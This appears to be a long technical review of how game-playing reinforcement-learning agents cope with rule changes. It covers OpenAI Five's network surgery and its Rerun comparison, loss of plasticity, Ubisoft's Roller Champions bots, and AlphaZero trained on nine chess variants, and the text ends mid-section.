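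OpenAI describes a leftover part of the network that turned out to matter. "Team spirit" is a setting that determines how much a hero's reward depends on the whole team's success. OpenAI had briefly trained the agent with four values of this setting, each represented in the network by 128 numbers. After OpenAI dropped the experiment, one set of 128 numbers remained as a constant input. Mathematically, this input could do nothing that the bias could not, so nobody expected it to matter.

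While investigating a failed surgery, a team member replaced the 128 numbers with zeros. The edited agent won about 55% of games against the unedited one. Random changes to the numbers always made the agent worse, and the team could not explain why zeros helped. The team suspected that training had missed the improvement because the agent's shaped reward, which includes the small rewards for events during a game, was about the same with or without the change. Surgery that exactly preserves an agent's behaviour will also preserve this kind of flaw.

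One way around the restriction is to train a new network to imitate the old one's actions, which allows the two to have entirely different designs. Berner and colleagues note that OpenAI did this successfully in a separate project, in which a robot hand solved a Rubik's Cube. However, imitation requires extra training, whereas most of the edits to OpenAI Five took effect immediately.

### Finding the weights to keep

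All these edits require knowing which old weights belong to which inputs. Suppose a network's first input is a hero's maximum health and its second is attack damage. If a new version inserts armour between them, attack damage becomes the third input. A program that copied weights by position would apply the attack-damage weights to armour. OpenAI Five had thousands of inputs, and matching them to their old weights took much manual work.

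Raiman, Zhang and Dennison (2019) automated this step in *Neural Network Surgery with Sets*. Their method names every input and records which weights interact with it. One way to find these weights is to set a single input to 1 and all others to 0, then calculate the gradients. A first-layer weight's gradient includes its input as a factor, so only weights attached to the active input have nonzero gradients. The other way is to run a copy of the network that passes along labels instead of numbers, and note which labels reach each weight. A program then compares the records for the old and new networks, copies the weights whose inputs have only moved, and marks where new weights are needed.

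Raiman and colleagues tested both methods on the network that played OG, the reigning world champions, by adding 12 new features for each hero. Both methods found every interaction between inputs and weights and transferred 98.68% of the old weights. On an ordinary computer, the label method took 38 seconds and the gradient method took 908. With ordinary random weights, the gradient method found only 49% of the interactions, because some types of unit can block a gradient even where a connection exists.

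The test measured how many weights the program could carry over, but not how well the edited network played afterwards. Copied weights can also still change once training resumes. Raiman and colleagues leave open the problem of how to continue training "without scrambling transferred weights".

### The list of changes

Berner and colleagues list the successful surgeries and major game changes, which fall on fifteen dates. The last column below gives the difference between successive totals in their list.

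| Date | Change | Weights added or removed |
|---|---|---|
| 17 Aug 2018 | Dota 2 version 7.19 | +122,802 |
| 18 Aug | One courier per team; no more "cheating" observations | +245,952 |
| 26 Aug | LSTM of twice the size | +112,932,400 |
| 27 Sep | Support for more heroes | +71,811 |
| 3 Oct | Observation of when Roshan, a powerful monster, appears | +16 |
| 12 Oct | Bottle (an item) | +2,304 |
| 19 Oct | Observation of shop stock; fewer obsolete observations | −524,880 |
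| 24 Oct | Timers for neutral creeps and runes | −58 |
| 7 Nov | Observation of item-swap delay; fewer obsolete observations | −65,558 |
| 28 Nov | Divine Rapier (an item); better observation of enemy heroes with outdated information | +360 |
| 10 Dec | Observation of effects on units other than heroes | +1,156,496 |
| 14 Dec | Buyback; use of consumable items on allies; two new observations | +272,630 |
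| 20 Dec | Dota 2 version 7.20; observation of empty inventory slots | +28,860 |
| 23 Jan 2019 | Better observation of area effects, effect durations and one item | +816,336 |
| 5 Apr | Dota 2 version 7.21 | +6,824 |

Only three of the fifteen entries are Valve patches. The other twelve come from the developers' own decisions: six change only the agent's observations, one enlarges the LSTM, and five bring the agent's version of the game closer to full Dota 2 or give the network control of more of it.

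The text of the same paper reports "over twenty surgeries", besides many failed attempts. Some dates in the list combine several changes, and counting each change separately gives 25. Raiman and colleagues report 18 major surgeries in one place and 20 in others. The list may also omit some early surgeries. OpenAI's August 2018 announcement describes weights that had been in training since 9 June, across six major revisions. The list starts on 30 June and has no edits before 17 August, and neither source explains the difference.

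The edits for the three Valve patches added a total of 158,486 weights, about 0.1% of the final network, but this number is a poor measure of how much the patches changed the game. For example, a new map can change where a hero should go, but it may need no new weights if the network already receives positions and terrain.

### Switching to a new version of Dota 2

According to the gaming site Hotspawn, the version 7.20 patch updated 100 of the game's 116 heroes and reworked the abilities of 37. It also moved monster camps, opened new routes across the map, changed how items affect movement speed, added five items and gave teleport scrolls their own inventory slot. OpenAI Five played fewer than 20 heroes, so many of the hero changes did not affect it, but it had to play on the new map.

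Surgery can make the network fit such a patch, but even a policy that chooses the same actions as the old one in every state may not work as well, because those actions may now have different results. OpenAI nevertheless found that it could usually install a new version of Dota 2 on the machines that played the training games and continue training. Berner and colleagues call this "relatively stable", because the old policy played well enough on the new version to adapt smoothly.

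OpenAI gives no ratings from just before and just after a patch to show how much skill the agent initially lost. Its curve of the agent's skill doesn't help much, because OpenAI rated every snapshot on the final version of the game, which handicaps the earlier ones. OpenAI thinks this handicap partly explains why the curve bends upwards around December 2018, when the agent gained control of a new action and moved to version 7.20.

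The developers also handled some of the adaptation themselves. Scripts still bought the items, so the network did not have to work out whether a new item was worth its price. According to OpenAI's announcement of the victory over OG, it also removed the hero Lich from the agent's pool because patch 7.20 had changed his abilities significantly, which left 17 heroes. Human professionals could also avoid an altered hero, but OpenAI made that choice for the agent and excluded Lich under the agreed match rules.

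The team also did not always switch to new patches quickly. Valve released 7.19 on 29 July 2018, and OpenAI moved the agent to it 19 days later. DBLTAP's *Dota 2 New Patch* dates the release of 7.20 to 19 November, 31 days before OpenAI's switch. The first version of 7.21 appeared in late January 2019, more than two months before OpenAI moved the agent to that series.

### Phasing in a change

A sudden change can do lasting damage in self-play because it also affects the agent's teammates and opponents. OpenAI learned this when it transferred control of buyback, which lets a player pay gold to revive a dead hero immediately, from a script to the network. On the first attempt, the team switched all the training games at once, and the network made worse buyback decisions than the script had.

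Poor buybacks alone would have done limited harm, but every hero in the training games was now misusing the action. The agent began to adapt its whole strategy to such games, and its overall skill fell significantly. Berner and colleagues thought it would probably have recovered in time, but only by repeating much of the training it had already completed.

They therefore phased in later changes whenever they could, a process they call annealing. At first, 0% of the training games used the new action or rule, and the share then rose slowly to 100%. If *a* is that share, the agent is in effect training for a weighted average of its results in both games:

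(1 − *a*) × result in the old game + *a* × result in the new game

While *a*, the share of games with the new action, is small, most weight updates still come from games in which the old strategy works. The agent can get better at using the new action in the remaining games before it affects the rest of its play. If the TrueSkill rating fell as the team raised the share, they went back and raised it more slowly.

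OpenAI did not always have time for this. In August 2018 it was preparing for two matches against professionals at The International, the annual Dota 2 championship. Until then, each of the agent's heroes had its own invulnerable courier, a unit that delivers items. In the normal game, the whole team shares one courier, and opponents can kill it. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) explains that the extra couriers had shaped the agent's style of play by bringing a steady supply of healing items, which let its heroes keep attacking where human players would have had to retreat.

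The team began training with a single courier only six days before that account appeared. It expected performance to drop temporarily but accepted this because spectators wanted to see the normal game. OpenAI Five lost both matches. OpenAI did not believe the courier change caused the losses and said the agent needed more training and bug fixes. It is hard to tell how much the change contributed, because OpenAI published no comparison of the agent's strength before and after it, and the opponents were much stronger than those the agent had beaten earlier in the month.

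### Teaching new content to a skilled agent

After The International, OpenAI spent several weeks training the agent with pools of up to 25 heroes. The agent reached about the 95th percentile of human players with the new heroes, but it was improving too slowly to reach professional level before the match with OG. OpenAI suggested that the network might be too small, or that the new heroes might need better-matched opponents or more training to catch up.

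A separate experiment makes it less likely that the number of heroes was the whole problem. When OpenAI trained small-scale agents from scratch with 80 heroes, early progress was only about 20% slower than with 17. This evidence is limited because the experiment covered only the start of training and tested the agents on just five heroes, but it is consistent with the idea that a hero is harder to learn when every opponent has already mastered the others. Surgery can add inputs for a new hero to a trained agent and preserve its skill with the old ones, but the agent still has to learn to play the new hero.

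The order of additions can matter too. Divine Rapier is a powerful item that falls to the ground when its owner dies, so an enemy can pick it up. OpenAI added it in November 2018 and noticed no harm. But when the team trained a fresh agent, called Rerun, with every item available from the start, using the Rapier caused the agent's skill to decline. The agent continued to improve after the team banned the item.

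Berner and colleagues suspect that the team-spirit setting caused the difference. The original agent's heroes already shared all their rewards when the Rapier was introduced, while Rerun's heroes still depended partly on individual rewards. Those individual rewards would have varied more when such a valuable item changed hands, which may have kept the value estimate from becoming reliable. The team did not test this explanation separately.

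### Restarting training

After surgery, the team had to restart the optimiser. OpenAI used one called Adam, which keeps two running averages for each weight: *m*, the average of recent gradients, and *v*, the average of their squares. Leaving out some small adjustments, it changes each weight by

−(learning rate) × *m* / √*v*

Adam's running averages of the gradients are unreliable after an edit because the new weights have no gradient history. OpenAI therefore set the learning rate to zero for the first several hours, so that Adam could update its averages as the agent played without changing the weights.

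The delay also gave the training games time to return to their normal mix of early, middle and late play. The machines sent data to the optimiser in short segments while games were still in progress. If all the games started together after a restart, the first segments would contain only openings, and an agent that learned from them straight away would practise only the beginning of the game. A training game could take up to two hours, so several hours were enough to restore the mix.

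The agent also trained against its older versions, and the team added a new snapshot to these opponents after every ten iterations of training. The machines that ran the opponents used the latest code, which was incompatible with the old snapshots after a change, so the developers had to apply the same edit to every snapshot as well as the current network.

An imperfect edit would permanently weaken these snapshots because they are frozen, whereas the current agent can recover through training. The agent meets an old opponent less often after beating it, so weakened snapshots would gradually drop out of use. That would limit the number of easy games but leave the agent fewer old strategies to practise against.

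### Eight days before the match with OG

OpenAI's last switch to a new game version had the tightest deadline. It moved the agent to version 7.21d on 5 April 2019, eight days before the match. Valve had released that version in late March, after a major tournament in Stockholm. In *Valve releases patch 7.21d following conclusion of Stockholm major*, a report for the esports site Win.gg, gabhernandez (2019) described its balance changes as small but significant. The list of surgeries has no earlier entry for the 7.21 series, so the agent probably had to adapt to the new items and abilities of 7.21 along with the 7.21d changes.

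OpenAI Five won the match on 13 April by two games to none. Berner and colleagues write that the late switch would have been impossible without the previous agent's weights, which is hard to dispute, since training Rerun from scratch took two months. They do not report how the agent would have played on 7.21d without the eight days of further training. The edit added only 6,824 weights to a network of more than 158 million, and nearly all the others had been in training for months under older versions of the game.

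## What surgery saved and what it cost

OpenAI switched off OpenAI Five on 22 April 2019. Less than a month later, it began training Rerun to find out how much time and money surgery had saved. Rerun started from random weights on Dota 2 version 7.21d, used the final network design and training code, and needed no surgery during training.

Rerun took two months and 150±5 petaflop/s-days of computation. (One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second, sustained for a day.) OpenAI Five had used 770±50 petaflop/s-days over ten months by the time it beat OG. Yet Rerun won more than 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five.

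Berner and colleagues give two end dates for Rerun, 12 June and 12 July 2019. The July date must be right, because the team changed one of the run's settings on day 42, and 12 June was only 25 days after the run began on 18 May.

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Days of training | 180, spread over ten months | About 55 |
| Petaflop/s-days | 770±50 | 150±5 |
| GPUs for optimisation | 480 to 1,536 | 512 |
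| Average uses of each piece of game data | 0.8 to 2.7 | 1.0 to 1.1 |
| Final learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.000005 |
| Final reward horizon | 840 seconds | 360 seconds |
| Final team spirit | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The reward horizon is roughly how far ahead in the game the agent takes rewards into account. The team stopped Rerun before it reached OpenAI Five's final settings because it had already surpassed the older agent, which was all they wanted to confirm. OpenAI expected Rerun to keep improving.

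At the start of day 42, Rerun's TrueSkill rating was 258, against 254 for the agent that beat OG. A lead of 4 points predicts a win rate of about 66%, whereas a 98% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 20 points. So either Rerun improved a lot in its last two weeks, or it did better against OpenAI Five than the ratings predicted.

### The price of twenty restarts

OpenAI estimated the saving by multiplying the 20 major surgeries by the two months that each replacement run from scratch would have taken, which gives 40 months instead of ten. At 150 petaflop/s-days per run, the 20 runs would have used 3,000 petaflop/s-days, about four times what OpenAI Five used.

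Berner and colleagues call this a naive comparison and concede that the team would probably have made fewer changes if each had meant starting again. One fresh run takes about a fifth of OpenAI Five's total computation, so surgery saved computation only if the team would otherwise have done more than five fresh runs. A team that saved up its changes and restarted every two months would have used roughly as much computation as surgery did.

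The estimate also assumes that every restart would have needed as much training as Rerun. That is too much for the early changes, because in August 2018 OpenAI Five was less than two months old and a fresh agent would only have had to catch up with that. Rerun reached a rating of 210 in 13 days and 232 in 20. But Rerun used settings that the team had spent ten months finding, which a restart in August 2018 would not have had. OpenAI's figures don't show which error is larger.

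Some features, such as the items Bottle and Divine Rapier, matter only in strong play. Surgery also let the team test these features on a strong agent straight away, whereas a fresh agent would have needed weeks of training before the tests were useful.

Most of the twenty changes were OpenAI's own, so the 40 months are a poor estimate of the training time needed to keep up with Valve's patches. Version 7.20 came out about sixteen weeks after 7.19, and 7.21 about ten weeks after that. A team with finished software could have fitted a two-month run into either gap, although its agent would have been out of date for most of the time. Smaller patches leave less time to retrain. OpenAI had eight days between its switch to 7.21d and the match with OG, and after 13 days Rerun's rating was still 44 points below that of the agent that played OG.

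All these totals count only the computation that adjusted the weights, which accounted for roughly 30% of the spending. Another 30% went on the GPUs that ran the policy during training games, 30% on the processors that ran Dota 2 itself, and the rest on overheads. If Rerun's spending was split the same way, its relative cost is still about a fifth, but each agent cost more than three times what these totals suggest.

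### Why Rerun could be so cheap

OpenAI could not have trained Rerun in June 2018 because the final environment did not exist yet. By watching OpenAI Five learn, the team worked out what the network should observe, which actions it should control and how to set up the training.

Some of this was expensive trial and error. The team had no spare computers for testing settings separately, so it experimented on the main run and reversed the changes that failed. In the last days before The International in August 2018, it changed the learning rate so often and so sharply that the graph looked like a city skyline, and the developers later called frantic tuning "designing skyscrapers". By the time of Rerun, the team knew enough to change only four settings, on a simple schedule.

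The way computation is counted also favors Rerun. Berner and colleagues note that AI researchers traditionally count only the final training run and leave out earlier attempts. Had OpenAI scrapped its agent after five months and started again, the published total would have left out those five months. Because surgery let the same agent continue training, OpenAI Five's 770 petaflop/s-days include much of the project's development, while Rerun's 150 include none of the earlier work that made it possible.

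Berner and colleagues agree that surgery has little use when the environment is finished and well understood from the start. A publisher's patch is a different case, since the agent's developers already have finished software and a trained agent when the patch arrives. To compare surgery with starting over, they would need to train the old agent and a fresh one on the new patch with equal computation and compare the results at several points. OpenAI has not published such a test for any of the three Valve patches.

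### Why OpenAI Five stopped improving

Berner and colleagues report that OpenAI Five levelled off at a lower skill than an agent trained from scratch could reach. They do not explain why, and they leave the problem to future research.

Part of the gap may come from unequal practice. OpenAI Five trained on version 7.21d for only 17 days before OpenAI switched it off, whereas Rerun trained only on that version. That would have helped Rerun in their games against each other, but a fairly small patch seems unlikely to account for a 98% win rate.

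OpenAI Five's final settings differed from Rerun's in ways that could have both helped and hurt it. Its longer reward horizon should have helped, because in a separate experiment a skilled agent improved when the team lengthened its horizon. Its learning rate was a fifth of Rerun's, which would have slowed any further progress. However, the team adjusted such settings when it saw progress stall, so the low rate may have been a response to the plateau rather than its cause.

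OpenAI Five also reused its game data more than Rerun did at times. It used each piece of data up to 2.7 times on average, while Rerun's average never went above 1.1. In small experiments on early training, using each piece two or three times made learning about half as fast.

Early habits are another possibility. OpenAI Five began in a simplified game and at first favoured large group fights over gathering resources. Its style later moved closer to that of human players, but Berner and colleagues write that it kept many of the characteristics it had learned early on. At least one small flaw did survive in this way, because training never improved the leftover "team spirit" numbers, although setting them to zero did. There is also some evidence against this explanation. When the team had successive versions of Rerun estimate the chance of winning throughout the first game against OG, their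 estimates converged on OpenAI Five's, so the two agents had learned to judge that game in much the same way, whatever their differences in play.

Long self-play can also make an agent too specialised. *Territory Paint Wars* (2026) studied two agents that learned a small territory game by playing each other. With further training, one agent's win rate against a random opponent fell from 73.5% to 21.6%, but its win rate against its partner stayed near 50%, so the self-play results didn't show the decline. To guard against this, OpenAI included older opponents in training and rated its agent against a fixed set of others. A collapse that large would have shown up in the ratings, but a milder one might not have.

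### Loss of plasticity

A more general explanation is loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to learn after long training. Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, define it by a comparison much like OpenAI's. Researchers train an old network and a freshly initialised one on the same new task, then subtract:

plasticity loss = error of the old network − error of the fresh network

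A positive result means the old network's history has put it at a disadvantage. OpenAI Five would probably get a positive result, although it and Rerun were not trained equally on the final version of the game. The definition doesn't specify a cause, so bad habits from an earlier version would also make the result positive.

The effect does occur with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the algorithm that trained both agents. Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used it to train agents that collect blue jewels and avoid red ones in small mazes. Each round of training replaced the previous 100 mazes with 100 new ones. After ten rounds, agents that kept their weights scored lower than agents restarted from random weights every round, even though all the mazes came from the same distribution and the old weights should have been a good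 starting point.

Juliani and Ash found that larger weights went with worse results, and that several methods of keeping weights small, or close to their starting values, reduced the problem. One possible reason is that large weights make each update matter less. *SingularClip* (2026) gives the relation for networks with normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through them:

effective learning rate = learning rate / size of the weights

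If a network's weights double in size, the same learning rate has half the effect. According to *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025), raising the effective rate again can restore a network's ability to learn. This may be relevant to OpenAI Five, whose team had cut the learning rate to a fiftieth of its starting value. If the weights had also grown, and the network's design made this relation apply, the effective rate would have fallen further. OpenAI published no weight measurements that would show whether this happened.

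Reduced exploration may contribute too. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (*Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) studied PPO agents that choose continuous actions, such as the movements of a robot arm. The agent varies its actions randomly around a preferred one, and the amount of variation, σ, tends to shrink during training. Under fairly mild assumptions, Grieco and colleagues proved that as σ approaches zero, the gradients grow at least in proportion to 1/σ. The sharpness of the loss, a measure of how abruptly the gradients change, grows with 1/σ². This growth makes training unstable unless the updates shrink.

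OpenAI Five chooses from separate actions, so it has no σ. Its nearest equivalent is a bonus for keeping its choices varied, which OpenAI cut to a tenth during training. OpenAI made the same cut for Rerun, so the cut alone can't explain why only one of the agents reached a plateau.

There are also reasons to doubt that plasticity loss was severe in OpenAI Five. One is that the team phased in new actions gradually. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (Liu and Mou, 2026) compared sudden and gradual changes of task on image and text problems, and found that networks lost much less plasticity when the change was gradual. One of its methods raises the share of examples from the new task step by step from 0 to 1, which is very close to what OpenAI did. The sudden changes it tested were also more drastic than a patch. Some reassigned every image a random label, whereas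 most of Dota 2 works the same after an update.

Another reason is that much of the network was fairly new, with about 72% of its weights dating from the doubling of the LSTM in August 2018. Those weights still had more than seven months to lose plasticity, and the loss might take less time than that. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) found the loss most pronounced early in training, though they used a different algorithm on simulated control tasks.

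The closest multi-agent evidence comes from *MEAL* (2025), a benchmark in which several agents learn a series of tasks. In a test of more than 10 billion steps, the agents lost plasticity, but notably less than in earlier single-agent studies. The proposed explanation is that the networks had separate outputs for each task, whereas OpenAI Five did not have separate outputs for each version of Dota 2.

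Researchers still disagree about what causes plasticity loss, and *AltNet* (2025), a proposed remedy, describes the precise cause as unknown. They can, however, test whether it is behind a particular plateau. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* (2023) describes a way to give a saved agent fresh weights without changing its behaviour. It adds the output of a new, untrained layer to the old layer's output and subtracts the output of an identical frozen copy:

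output = old layer + new layer − frozen copy of the new layer

At first the new layer and its copy cancel out, much as the zero weights in OpenAI's surgery keep a new unit from affecting the network's output. Training then changes only the new layer. If the agent starts to improve faster than an unmodified copy of the agent, lost plasticity was probably holding it back.

In the Atari game Space Invaders, agents improved faster after this edit. In Assault, the edit made no difference, even though the agent had reached a plateau. A plateau alone is therefore weak evidence of lost plasticity. OpenAI has not published a comparable test on OpenAI Five. The edit may be better at detecting lost plasticity than at restoring it. In Juliani and Ash's maze experiments with PPO, agents that received it did worse than agents that kept their old weights.

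### Heroes that OpenAI Five did not master

OpenAI Five played OG with a pool of 17 heroes, one fewer than the 18 OpenAI listed in August 2018. OpenAI had dropped Lich and had run out of time to reach professional level with the larger pool of 25 (OpenAI, 2019).

The number of possible match-ups does not seem to be the main obstacle. There are 4.9 million ways to pick two teams of five from 17 heroes, about 824 million from 25, and about 415 trillion from 80. Yet in OpenAI's small-scale experiment, agents trained with 80 heroes improved only slightly more slowly than those trained with fewer. They must have learned a great deal that applied to many heroes, since they could have seen only a tiny fraction of the match-ups.

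Berner and colleagues hypothesise from this result that an agent with the larger pool could reach a similarly high level with about 20% more training than Rerun. That would be roughly 180 petaflop/s-days, far less than OpenAI Five used for 17 heroes. But the experiment covered only about a week of training at an eighth of Rerun's scale, and the slowdown could grow later. Rerun used the 17-hero pool, so it doesn't show whether starting from scratch would have solved the problem.

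### Retraining for a smaller game

For a smaller game, developers can simply train a new agent after each change. Ubisoft did this while developing Roller Champions, a game in which two teams of three skate around an oval arena, carry a ball through checkpoints and throw it into a goal. *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions* (Iskander, Alonso and colleagues, 2020) reports that training a new model after a gameplay change took one to four days. Like OpenAI, Ubisoft used PPO and self-play.

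Ten million steps of training took about ten hours. The agents began to coordinate at around 30 million steps and stopped improving at around 100 million, after just over four days. The network was small, with three layers of 512 units, or roughly half a million weights. It received at most 78 numbers about the state of the game, compared with OpenAI Five's 16,000. Training used 3 to 15 copies of the game at once, whereas Rerun ran Dota 2 on 51,200 processor cores.

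The developers also left the time and score out of the network's inputs, so that the same model could play in modes that ended under different conditions. The actions included directions such as "clockwise" and "towards the ball" instead of plain coordinates, which let the agents learn the basics much faster.

New models adapted to new rules. In one early version, players got a speed bonus for skating behind one another, and agents on the same team stayed together for the whole match. After the designers weakened the bonus, agents spread out around the arena. Another early model used a dodge move to reverse direction abruptly and pass checkpoints faster, until the designers turned the move into a sidestep. Retraining therefore helped the designers find flaws in their rules and gave players updated opponents.

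But Ubisoft aimed for a much lower standard than OpenAI. It wanted bots that were fun to play with and could replace players who lost their connection. Iskander and colleagues sometimes preferred a model trained for 30 or 40 million steps to a stronger one trained for 60 million, because the stronger one was more predictable. They report no matches against expert players, so it is unclear how good an agent four days of training could produce.

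## AlphaZero trained from scratch for nine chess variants

In 2020, DeepMind researchers Nenad Tomašev, Ulrich Paquet and Demis Hassabis worked with former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik to find out how chess would change under nine variants, each of which alters one rule. They trained ten AlphaZero networks from random weights, one for each variant and one for classical chess. Comparing these networks gives an idea of how outdated an old network's knowledge would be after a small rule change.

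### The nine rules

The researchers left the board, the pieces and the starting position alone.

| Variant | Rule change |
|---|---|
| No-castling | Castling is illegal |
| No-castling (10) | Castling is illegal for each side's first ten moves |
| Pawn one square | Pawns can't move two squares, even on their first move |
| Stalemate=win | A player who stalemates the opponent wins |
| Torpedo | Pawns can move one or two squares from anywhere |
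| Semi-torpedo | Pawns can move two squares from their starting row or the row in front of it |
| Pawn-back | Pawns can also move one square back, as far as their starting row |
| Pawn-sideways | Pawns can also move one square sideways |
| Self-capture | Players can capture their own pieces |

Pawn-back and Pawn-sideways needed a second change. In ordinary chess, a game is drawn after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. A pawn that can step back and forth could restart that count for ever, so backward and sideways pawn moves no longer restart it. (In Pawn-back, no pawn move does.)

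Some consequences of the new rules are easy to work out. In the Chess.com report *New AlphaZero Paper Explores Chess Variants*, Doggers points out that a king and two knights win against a lone king in Stalemate=win. They can't force checkmate in ordinary chess. Most of the others became clear only from AlphaZero's games.

### The experience behind each network

All ten networks had the same design and the same training settings. Training took one million steps, each on a batch of 4,096 positions, and the program ran 800 search simulations before every move. It generated far more positions than it trained on, using each one 0.12 times on average. These settings imply the following totals for one network (a calculation, not a published count):

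1,000,000 × 4,096 ≈ 4.1 billion positions sampled for training

4.1 billion ÷ 0.12 ≈ 34 billion positions generated in self-play

The finished network's classical games had a median length of 68 moves by each side. If the training games were about as long, 34 billion positions correspond to some 250 million games, far more than the 44 million of the original chess run. The original run had 30% fewer training steps, which explains only a small part of the difference. *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero*, a later version of the study published in *Communications of the ACM*, says the team used the original training configuration and hardware. Either the training games were much longer than the finished network's games, or the program played more games per training step than in the original run.

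At the original AlphaZero's training speed, a million steps would take about 13 hours on thousands of TPU chips. Tomašev and colleagues compare this with the decades human players would need to explore a new variant. A laboratory with this hardware could practically train from scratch for each of the nine variants.

Training from scratch has since become possible on much smaller machines. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a chess network from random weights in two and a half days on one computer with eight GPUs, using 3.25 million games. With 100,000 search simulations per move, the network reached a rating of 3,251 against versions of Stockfish with limited search, though this rating is not comparable with AlphaZero's. Without search, it rated only about 1,700.

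Much of the saving came from reusing data. Braun allowed four training uses per new position, so the run needed roughly 209 million positions for its 837 million uses. The estimate for each of DeepMind's networks is about 160 times higher.

### How the results changed

Each finished network played 10,000 games against itself at one second per move and 1,000 games at one minute per move. White's score counts a win as one point and a draw as half a point. The last three columns give the estimated value of each piece in pawns.

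| Variant | Draws, 1 second | Draws, 1 minute | White's score, 1 minute | Knight | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 88.2% | 97.9% | 50.8% | 3.05 | 5.63 | 9.50 |
| No-castling | 84.4% | 96.8% | 51.3% | 2.97 | 5.02 | 9.49 |
| No-castling (10) | 90.0% | 98.5% | 50.4% | 3.14 | 5.37 | 9.85 |
| Pawn one square | 88.9% | 98.8% | 50.3% | 2.95 | 5.36 | 9.62 |
| Stalemate=win | 86.1% | 97.1% | 51.1% | 2.95 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
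| Torpedo | 71.9% | 89.4% | 54.0% | 2.25 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Semi-torpedo | 81.0% | 96.4% | 50.9% | 2.72 | 4.69 | 8.30 |
| Pawn-back | 91.6% | 99.0% | 50.1% | 2.65 | 4.67 | 9.39 |
| Pawn-sideways | 88.2% | 98.0% | 50.5% | 1.80 | 2.99 | 5.92 |
| Self-capture | 87.8% | 98.1% | 50.8% | 3.10 | 5.34 | 9.42 |

Torpedo stands out because White's advantage over an even score is 4.0 percentage points, five times as large as in classical chess. Most of the other differences at one minute per move are small enough that they could be due to chance. For example, Tomašev and colleagues estimate a 94% probability that White's advantage is larger in No-castling than in classical chess.

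The results suggest that when castling is banned, exposed kings lead to more attacking play, not less. No-castling chess produced fewer draws than classical chess at both speeds. Kramnik, who studied the games, found them sharper, with both sides often attacking each other's kings at the same time.

Banning castling for only the first ten moves had the opposite effect, making draws more common than in classical chess. AlphaZero usually played slow, closed openings and castled later. A rule halfway between two others does not necessarily lead to play halfway between them, so interpolating between known variants would be a risky way to predict good play in a new one.

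### How good moves changed

Similar overall results can hide very different play. Pawn-sideways has almost the same draw rate and score for White as classical chess, but the pieces have very different values. Tomašev and colleagues estimated these values by fitting a simple formula to the fast games:

predicted result = tanh(*w*₀ + *w*₁*d*₁ + … + *w*₅*d*₅)

Each *d* is the difference between the two players' counts of one type of piece, and each *w* is a fitted weight. The tanh function keeps the prediction on the same scale as AlphaZero's value estimate. Dividing the weights by the pawn's weight gives each piece's value in pawns. For classical chess, the method came close to the traditional values of 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen.

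Trading a knight for two pawns loses about 1.05 pawns' worth of material in classical chess. In Pawn-sideways it gains 0.2, because pawns are worth more relative to the other pieces, and AlphaZero often made such trades in that variant. A value estimate trained on classical chess would rate them as bad, although the knight moves the same way in both games.

AlphaZero also used the new moves often. The two sets of games give slightly different figures:

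| Move | 1 second per move | 1 minute per move |
|---|---|---|
| Torpedo: new two-square pawn move | 94% of games | 94% of games |
| Semi-torpedo: new two-square pawn move | 88% | 83% |
| Pawn-back: backward pawn move | 96.3% | 97% |
| Pawn-sideways: sideways pawn move | 99.6% | 100% |
| Self-capture: capture of own piece | 52.5% | 42% |

Sideways pawn moves made up 12% of all moves in the slower Pawn-sideways games. In Self-capture, self-captures made up only 0.7% of moves in the fast games, and most of them sacrificed a pawn. In Stalemate=win, stalemate decided 31% of the slower games that had a winner, but AlphaZero did not favor either stalemate or checkmate, so the 31% includes games that it could also have won by checkmate.

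The rule changes also affected how well openings worked, and the same rule could help White in one opening and hurt White in another. The researchers had AlphaZero play 1,000 fast games from each of several standard openings. In the Chigorin Defence, White won 197 games under classical rules and 720 when pawns could move sideways. In the Dutch Defence, the same rule change reduced White's wins from 218 to 139. A player therefore couldn't adapt to sideways pawns just by rating all of Black's openings higher or all of them lower.

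Removing a move can increase a player's reasonable choices. When White opens with the king's pawn in classical chess, AlphaZero's policy strongly favours a line called the Berlin Defence, in which White's main reply is to castle. Tomašev and colleagues used the spread of the policy's probabilities to estimate how many 20-move sequences (ten moves by each side) were plausible after the king's pawn opening. They estimated 20 billion in classical chess and 810 billion without castling.

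### How far the old policy would be wrong

The study never ran the classical network under a new rule, but it did compare the networks' opening policies. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which indicates how poorly one set of probabilities, *q*, predicts sequences drawn from another, *p*:

*D*(*p*‖*q*) = average of [log *p*(*s*) − log *q*(*s*)] over sequences *s* drawn from *p*

A divergence of 0 means the two sets are identical. With the variant's policy as *p* and the classical policy as *q*, the divergence was 2.50 for Stalemate=win, 7.17 for No-castling (10), 13.19 for No-castling and 20.28 for Pawn one square.

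If the No-castling figure covers the first 20 moves of a game, counting both sides, the classical policy gives each move in a typical sequence about half the probability that the specialist does (a factor of *e*^(13.19/20), or 1.9). For Stalemate=win the factor is only 1.13, which fits Kramnik's view that the rule mainly affects endgames.

The classical policy would probably do somewhat better in practice than these figures suggest. In variants that ban castling or two-square pawn moves, it still assigns those moves some probability. AlphaZero normally filters out illegal moves, which would close part of the gap without any training.

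For variants that add moves, the divergence is infinite because the classical policy gives the new moves, such as a sideways pawn move, a probability of zero. The researchers therefore measured these variants only in the other direction, by how well the new policies predicted classical openings.

The classical network's design has room for most of the new moves, even when the divergence is infinite. In the move encoding that Silver and colleagues describe, 56 of the 73 output grids represent a piece of any type moving one to seven squares in any of eight directions. These grids have entries for sideways and backward pawn moves, two-square pawn jumps and captures of one's own pieces. A few rare moves have no entry, such as a two-square pawn jump that promotes to a knight. If the variant networks kept this encoding, DeepMind could have continued training the classical network in almost every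 variant without surgery.

### How strong the networks were

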